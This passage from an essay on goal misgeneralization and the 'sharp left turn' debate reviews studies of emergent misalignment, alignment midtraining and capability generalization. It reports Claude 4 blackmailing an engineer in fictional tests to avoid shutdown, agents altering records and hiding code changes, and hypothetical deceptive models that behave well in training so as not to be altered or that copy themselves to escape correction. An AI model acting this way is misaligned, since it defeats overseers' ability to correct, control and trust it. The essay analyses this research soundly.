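Many other attempts were not good enough to publish. In one, the researchers suspected that a model prompted to summarize news articles would learn to state facts about the world, and would therefore invent facts when it summarized an essay that contained none. It sometimes did, but overall it behaved oddly rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

### Insecure code and broader harm

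InstructGPT's advice on shoplifting is one answer from one model. Researchers have since tested more systematically how far trained values carry over in language models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning that they trained it further, on a small dataset of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no explanation.

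The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, recommending violence or asserting that AI should enslave humans. On a set of eight such questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this *emergent misalignment*.

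Models trained on secure code did not behave this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that it depends on the intention the answers appear to express.

Betley and colleagues also maintain that emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and not directed at a goal. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, one referee asked how the two were related. They replied that both involve unintended generalization, but that it is hard to claim these models have goals at all. In one test, it made no important difference whether the prompt offered points or took them away. The reply satisfied that referee but not another, who argued that the model infers a hidden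 objective from the code and carries it over to ordinary questions. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also classes both phenomena as "unintended misgeneralization".

The referee is right that the training data fit "write insecure code" and "harm the user" equally well. But the DeepMind definition also requires behaviour in the new setting to be consistent with some other goal, and a model that gives harmful answers to one question in five is not reliably pursuing harm. The result is therefore better evidence about how far alignment generalizes than of goal misgeneralization. It also complicates the idea that skills generalize further than values, because a tendency acquired in coding spread to subjects far from coding.

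### Good conduct can spread as well

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good conduct spreads in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They compared this model with one that received the same amount of training without the replacement.

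The model with the new data did better on 44 of 53 separately built tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its scores across all 53 were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were only about health, and the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations, including ones for deception and cheating on code. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

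Rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven of ten representative tests, whereas rewarding general helpfulness on the same conversations produced no significant gain, so seeing the conversations was not enough. Part of the change was greater caution, as refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. But in cases where neither model refused, the new model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

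The intended behavior carried over, so none of this is goal misgeneralization. It is a counterexample to any claim that alignment never generalizes beyond its training, though Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their training and test situations may both require honesty. They suspect that a few broad traits explain many alignment scores. The evidence for this is modest, because the average correlation between pairs of alignment tests across OpenAI's models was 0.107.

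How training on a value will generalize is also hard to predict from the value's wording. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) reports that, in a study of 66 values, a model's internal activity while applying a value predicted the side effects of training on it better than a written description did.

### Documents about well-behaved AIs

A language model first learns from a vast amount of text, and developers then train it to act as an assistant. Some researchers add a stage in between, called *midtraining*, in which they train the model on documents chosen to shape its later behaviour. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes three versions of a model similar to the company's o4-mini. The first was trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, or pieces of words) depicting AIs that choose the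 aligned action, the second was trained on the same number of documents depicting AIs that choose the misaligned action, and the third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same training in reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the training documents, the versions ranked as expected. The gap was smaller on questions from a textbook on AI safety. In chats, the version trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same on most tests, though the bad-AI version did better on one. On tests where the model acted as an agent, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

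The training method had no lasting effect, but no version was shown to pursue a wrong goal competently. The reasoning training is just as relevant to the larger claim. It rewarded only correct work in areas such as mathematics and coding, yet scores on all but one of the chat tests of alignment rose during this training.

Other documents have had much larger effects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic gave two copies of a small model different documents about why an AI might like certain cheeses. One set attributed the preferences to affordability and the other to a fondness for American things. They then trained both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. The first copy came to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second favoured pro-American political positions.

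The chats were underspecified in the same way as the reward for reaching a yellow line, and the earlier documents determined which value the model learned from them. This would resemble goal misgeneralization if the designers had wanted affordability and got patriotism, but here they chose the outcome. Li and colleagues also used the method on larger models, with documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced. In tests where an AI agent faces replacement, combining the method with ordinary fine-tuning reduced harmful acts from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another.

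### Teaching reasons as well as actions

In similar tests using fictional scenarios, Anthropic's own model, Claude 4, had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in Claude's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tool use. They suggest that Claude, in an unfamiliar setting, fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in one scenario when the AI in it had a different name.

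Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios like the test reduced the average rate of misconduct across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also gave ethical reasons for declining reduced it to about 3%. However, training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved more often than its successors in situations very unlike the test.

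A different dataset, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma and the AI itself has nothing to gain or lose, generalized better. Three million tokens of this data worked as well on the original tests as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling those tests, and the resulting model also did best in the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misconduct rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

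Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about those principles and on stories of admirable AIs. In the best case, this reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This differs from OpenAI's result, but the methods also differed, so neither result shows what such documents do in general. Anthropic's documents described the intended character of its own model, and the later training rewarded harmlessness, whereas OpenAI used accounts of fictional AIs and followed them with training in reasoning.

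The original blackmail comes closer to goal misgeneralization than anything else in these tests. Claude acted competently to stay in operation and pursue its assigned task, and a fairly small amount of further training made it behave as intended. If its earlier feedback never favoured such behaviour, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, the case largely fits the DeepMind definition. It is weaker evidence that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because Claude's capability training may have covered tool use directly while its alignment training did not.

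The later remedies worked on the blackmail scenarios, but that has not settled how far alignment can be made to generalize. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic tested AI agents in new simulated workplaces and again found them misbehaving, for example by altering records and hiding code changes.

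## How the two sides of the sharp left turn debate read the experiments

Soares does not mention CoinRun in the essay that introduced the sharp left turn. He argues from human evolution. Natural selection gave our ancestors hunger and a sex drive because apes that had them left more descendants. Humans eventually became clever enough to understand this and could have made leaving descendants their aim, but they invented condoms instead. Soares expects something similar from AI, and his argument has five premises:

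- An AI's capabilities will at some point reach far beyond its training.
- Training leaves the AI's goal open, as a "free parameter".
- Nothing pulls that goal back towards the one its designers intended.
- Growing capability breaks the alignment that earlier training seemed to produce.
- This happens at a transition that people are not prepared to manage.

Soares's argument relies on the idea of an "attractor well", a state that many different starting points lead to. He considers good reasoning such a state because systems learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully from very different tasks. Those lessons help with almost any goal, so learning them does not bring a system's goal closer to the intended one. They can also undermine training to accept shutdown, because a system that plans well has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever its goal. Soares imagines a company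 whose AI follows instructions in English, leaves a game when an operator tells it to, and answers moral questions correctly. Once its capabilities generalize further, it still avoids wishful thinking but no longer accepts shutdown. He thinks people could solve this problem, as they have solved others in science, but that almost nobody is working on it.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind, several of whom also worked on the misgeneralization paper, reduced the prediction to three claims: capabilities will generalize to many domains, alignment techniques that used to work will fail during the transition, and humans will notice the problem too late or fail to fix it in time. They list as optional the claims that capabilities in different domains will arrive together and that they will arrive abruptly. Either would increase the danger, but a gradual transition would not refute the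 prediction.

Mostly other people connected the prediction to the experiments. One reader of Soares's essay cited Langosco and colleagues' paper as a possible example of what he meant, and asked why he then concentrated on future systems when researchers could study the failure in existing ones. *Institutional AI* calls goal misgeneralization studies the most direct empirical evidence that goals emerge spontaneously. But a review of Soares's essay titled *Sharp Left Turn* complains that readers keep missing his point. It argues that the prediction is about how training changes a system as it becomes more capable, and is not just the observation that capabilities have so far generalized better than alignment. The review does not discuss CoinRun, but if it is right, a trained agent running past a coin can at most illustrate the outcome of that change.

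### Skills that survived by design

The experiments provide little evidence about whether capabilities will generalize far beyond training. Langosco and colleagues chose changes, such as moving a coin, that left the agent's ability to navigate intact. When the DeepMind team turned an agent's view upside down, the agent lost its competence. Neither result shows that skills learned in games would extend to a field as different as bioengineering.

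Both definitions of goal misgeneralization also count a case only if the agent keeps its skill, and Shah and colleagues selected examples in which the model behaved well in training and badly in the new setting. Suppose two laboratories each try 100 changes to an agent's setting. In the first, 90 changes destroy the agent's skill, 7 leave both skill and goal intact, and 3 produce goal misgeneralization. In the second, the numbers are 5, 5 and 90. If each laboratory publishes three cases of goal misgeneralization, their papers will look the same, although only the second has found that goals usually fail when skills carry over.

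One reader of the DeepMind team's announcement concluded that a system can lose its goal while staying surprisingly competent, but usually does not. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, agreed about the systems of the time but not about future ones, which he expects to be more general and more competent. If this reasonable forecast is right, incoherent failures should become rarer. They would not necessarily be replaced by competent pursuit of the wrong goal, because a more capable system might also keep the intended goal more often.

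Another commenter thought the examples were failures of capability and did not make rebellious AI more believable. In one, the environment changed and the agent had no chance to learn from the change, so its failure was unsurprising. In Tree Gridworld, the agent could keep learning, and it eventually learned to chop sustainably. The commenter thought a more sophisticated system might have foreseen the problem.

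The objection about learning is weak, because a system can already know how to do the right thing when its situation changes, as the Monster Gridworld agents had already learned to collect apples. The objection about foresight is stronger, because better knowledge of how trees grow back might alone have corrected the Tree Gridworld agent's behaviour. Soares has in mind an AI that fully understands what its designers wanted and does something else. None of the game experiments includes an agent with that understanding.

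### A goal that training leaves open

The experiments give much better support to the premise that training does not determine which goal an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues compare their results with a known problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the true one may be impossible to identify. The agents in their experiments show a similar problem even though the reward is known, because several goals can earn it equally well in training.

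The term "free parameter" still overstates how arbitrary the result is. The preferences of Brown and Young's maze agents depended in regular ways on the features of the rewarded object. They also depended on the order of training, and when two training goals shared a feature, reversing that order could change the final preferences considerably. The reward does not determine the goal, but the rest of the training process influences it in ways that researchers can partly predict.

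Moving the coin in a small share of levels greatly improved the CoinRun agents, so one could object that designers can close the gap with more varied training. That requires them to know what to vary or to automatically generate situations that reveal a wrong goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did in their grid worlds. For an AI that acts in the world, some of these situations may be impossible to stage convincingly. *Broadening the training set for alignment* (2026) proposes adding decisions such as whether to evade human control and how to run the world if the opportunity arose. It also warns that such training could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system.

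Deception is a worse problem for varied training. A deceptive model would have a goal other than the intended one and would behave well in every training situation, however varied, because it predicts that its designers would alter it if they found out. The CoinRun agents could make no such prediction, and their mistake was visible as soon as the coin moved. The success of varied training in CoinRun therefore offers little reassurance about deceptive models, though the CoinRun results also give no reason to expect such models to appear.

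### An agent that changes its goal during training

Soares's remaining premises concern a transition, which most of the experiments could not have captured because researchers tested the networks only after training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed agents during training. The agents were always rewarded for reaching the single piece of cheese in an otherwise empty 11 by 11 grid. The cheese could be anywhere in a fraction α of the episodes and was in the top left corner in the rest.

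With α at 0.6, a typical agent began by moving up or left at random, no matter where the cheese was. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally it went directly to the cheese. The agent spent a long time in each of the first two stages and switched between stages quickly. In some other settings, agents skipped the second stage. If the cheese was always in the corner during training, the agent never learned to look for it elsewhere.

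Elliott and colleagues explain these jumps as a trade-off between regret, the reward that a policy misses, and complexity. They measure complexity with the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which is roughly a measure of how precisely the network's parameters must be set to produce the policy. Let policy 1 be simple and have regret G₁, and let policy 2 be more complex and have a lower regret G₂. In their theory, an idealized learner that has seen n episodes still prefers the simple policy as long as

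λ₂ − λ₁ > (n / log n) · (G₁ − G₂)

In 25 agents trained with α at 0.6, the average estimate of λ was about 28 in the first stage, 126 in the corner-seeking stage and 329 in the last. The difference in complexity between the last two stages is 203, so if going to the corner has a regret 0.05 higher than going to the cheese, the learner switches after about 43,000 episodes. If the cheese is always in the corner, both policies earn the same in training, the formula's right-hand side is zero, and the learner keeps the simpler policy however long it trains. Elliott and colleagues have not proved that ordinary training follows this rule, but in their agents λ rose sharply at each jump.

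This abrupt change of goal during training is reassuring, because the agent became better at earning the reward and closer to the intended goal at the same time. It did so because enough episodes penalized going to the corner. The result is consistent with Soares's claim that growing skill alone does not correct a goal, but it does not support his premise that growing skill breaks alignment. Elliott and colleagues suggest one way it might, though they did not test it. Gaining resources or control helps with many tasks, and a policy that always does this could be simpler than one that adapts its behaviour to each task, so training might settle on it even if it earned less reward.

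*Sharp Left Turn* describes a different kind of switch. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together serve some goal fairly well. A more coherent agent would perform better, so training moves the network towards one. But the coherent agent would store its goal differently, and nothing in training would favour copying the old goal across. If this is right, good behaviour in early versions of an AI is little evidence of how later ones will behave. Brown and Young's results count slightly against it, since preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second. But their agents were small mazerunners that never became coherent planners of the kind the review describes.

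*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a simpler reason why growing capability might make matters worse. A system might plan with one component that predicts the results of its actions and another that predicts their reward. If the reward predictions are biased, improving the first component helps the system pursue the wrong goal more effectively. This makes an existing fault more harmful. Soares's claim is stronger, because he expects alignment that really was working to stop working.

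No experiment includes people trying to manage the transition. The DeepMind team points out that continued training doesn't guarantee correction, because a system could act in a way that puts it beyond correction, for instance by running a copy of itself on another server. Something similar happens on a small scale in the variant of Tree Gridworld where a fully cleared grid stays empty, so the agent cannot recover. In the standard version, trees eventually return and the agent recovers.

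### What human evolution is evidence of

Since Soares relies on evolution, his critics have mostly attacked that analogy. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution shaped human learning only indirectly, through the genome, whereas developers train the whole AI system directly. In a 2023 post he also denies that human history is a case of training followed by deployment. On his account, modern people learn from birth in the modern world, so they are new copies of the system trained on different data, not copies trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Their use of contraception therefore doesn't show how a trained system behaves when its surroundings change.

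Pope argues that human capabilities grew suddenly because culture eased a bottleneck that AI doesn't have. Other animals lose nearly everything they learn when they die, and natural selection makes only one small change to the genome per generation. If a human brain makes two small updates a second, it makes over a billion in 20 years. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of that learning, it accumulates improvements about 100,000 times faster than natural selection. AI developers don't discard billions of learning steps for every adjustment they make, so Pope sees no comparable source of sudden gains for AI.

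He later put the point in terms of probability. Let E be the sudden rise of humans, and let F be the hypothesis that some general feature of learning processes causes sharp left turns. Then

P(F | E) = P(E | F) · P(F) / [P(E | F) · P(F) + P(E | not F) · P(not F)]

Suppose F has a prior probability of 50% and would make E certain. If E had a 10% chance without F, observing E raises the probability of F to 91%. If E had a 98% chance without F, observing E raises the probability of F to 50.5%. Pope thinks the second case is close to the truth, because culture would have produced the human turn even if F were false.

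The writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that everyone would find it reassuring about AI if civilization had taken millions of years to develop and people had consciously pursued genetic fitness, so what actually happened must count as a reason for concern. This is correct, but the amount of evidence depends on how likely the reassuring history was, and Pope considers it close to impossible. Mowshowitz also thinks that AIs doing AI research would resemble human culture enough to produce a similar jump. If people's values depend so heavily on the data they learn from, he sees little comfort in that, because developers will keep training new systems on new data.

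Pope's objection to the evolution analogy does not apply to CoinRun, where researchers trained a network in one setting and ran the same network in another. By his criterion, the experiments are better evidence about misgeneralization in AI than human history is, though this is an inference from his argument and not a claim he makes in it. The experiments cannot replace evolution in Soares's argument, because the agents never undergo anything like the growth in capability that humans did.

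### Whether alignment might generalize further

Some sceptics think the slogan is backwards. According to Byrnes's summary, Pope and Beren Millidge argue that people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. An AI that learns preferences from people can therefore learn preferences about things nobody can yet do, so its alignment may extend further than its capabilities.

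The CoinRun and maze agents do not test this argument, because they received pixels and rewards and could not learn what people want in general. Language models are a fairer test, but the results are mixed. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that good conduct, once rewarded, spread to new tasks, while OpenAI found that the effect of alignment documents faded as the tests became less like the documents. Pope also expects existing alignment techniques to keep working as capabilities advance. He compared eight such techniques with eleven recent improvements in capability and expected no catastrophic conflict between them. Mowshowitz objected that these improvements were all at roughly the same level, whereas the worry is about much larger ones.

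Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much an AI does without supervision. Human knowledge grows because people produce ideas, select the good ones and build on them without an outside teacher. This creates new options, such as ice cream and video games, and people's old drives respond to them in surprising ways. An AI that did the same would keep changing its own situation, and Byrnes doubts that its good motives would survive those changes. If people stay involved at each step, they can correct the AI as new options appear, and Millidge's optimism makes more sense. Byrnes expects that involvement to shrink and leans towards pessimism. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers, not the agent, changed the situation, and they did so only once.

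The 2026 essay from Goodfire AI explains why skills might survive such changes better than goals. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that logarithm calculations usually give answers beginning with 2. If it uses the rule to design a bridge, the calculation will conflict with other results, so the model has a reason to find the error whatever its goal. Now suppose that training meant to make the model kind has also made it want people to depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but nothing in the world will show that the desire is mistaken. Whether the model tries to change depends on what it already wants. Yudkowsky had made the same point when he wrote that "reality hits back" at wrong beliefs.

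The argument is plausible for a system that reasons about its own mistakes, and it offers a concrete mechanism for Soares's attractor well. It is weaker for a model that already wants to have the values its trainers intended, because that model would have a reason to correct its goals as well. The essay accepts this but argues that the trainers would first have to instil that desire reliably. The game experiments can't settle the question, because a fixed network corrects neither its beliefs nor its goals.

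Soares says he would not count AIs' good answers to moral questions as much evidence against his view. He expects AIs to improve on many measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and thinks this will create a false sense of security. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AIs passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he cannot say exactly which thresholds. But if success before the turn is weak evidence about what happens after it, failure should be too, so by his own standard an agent that runs past a coin is weak evidence for the sharp left turn.
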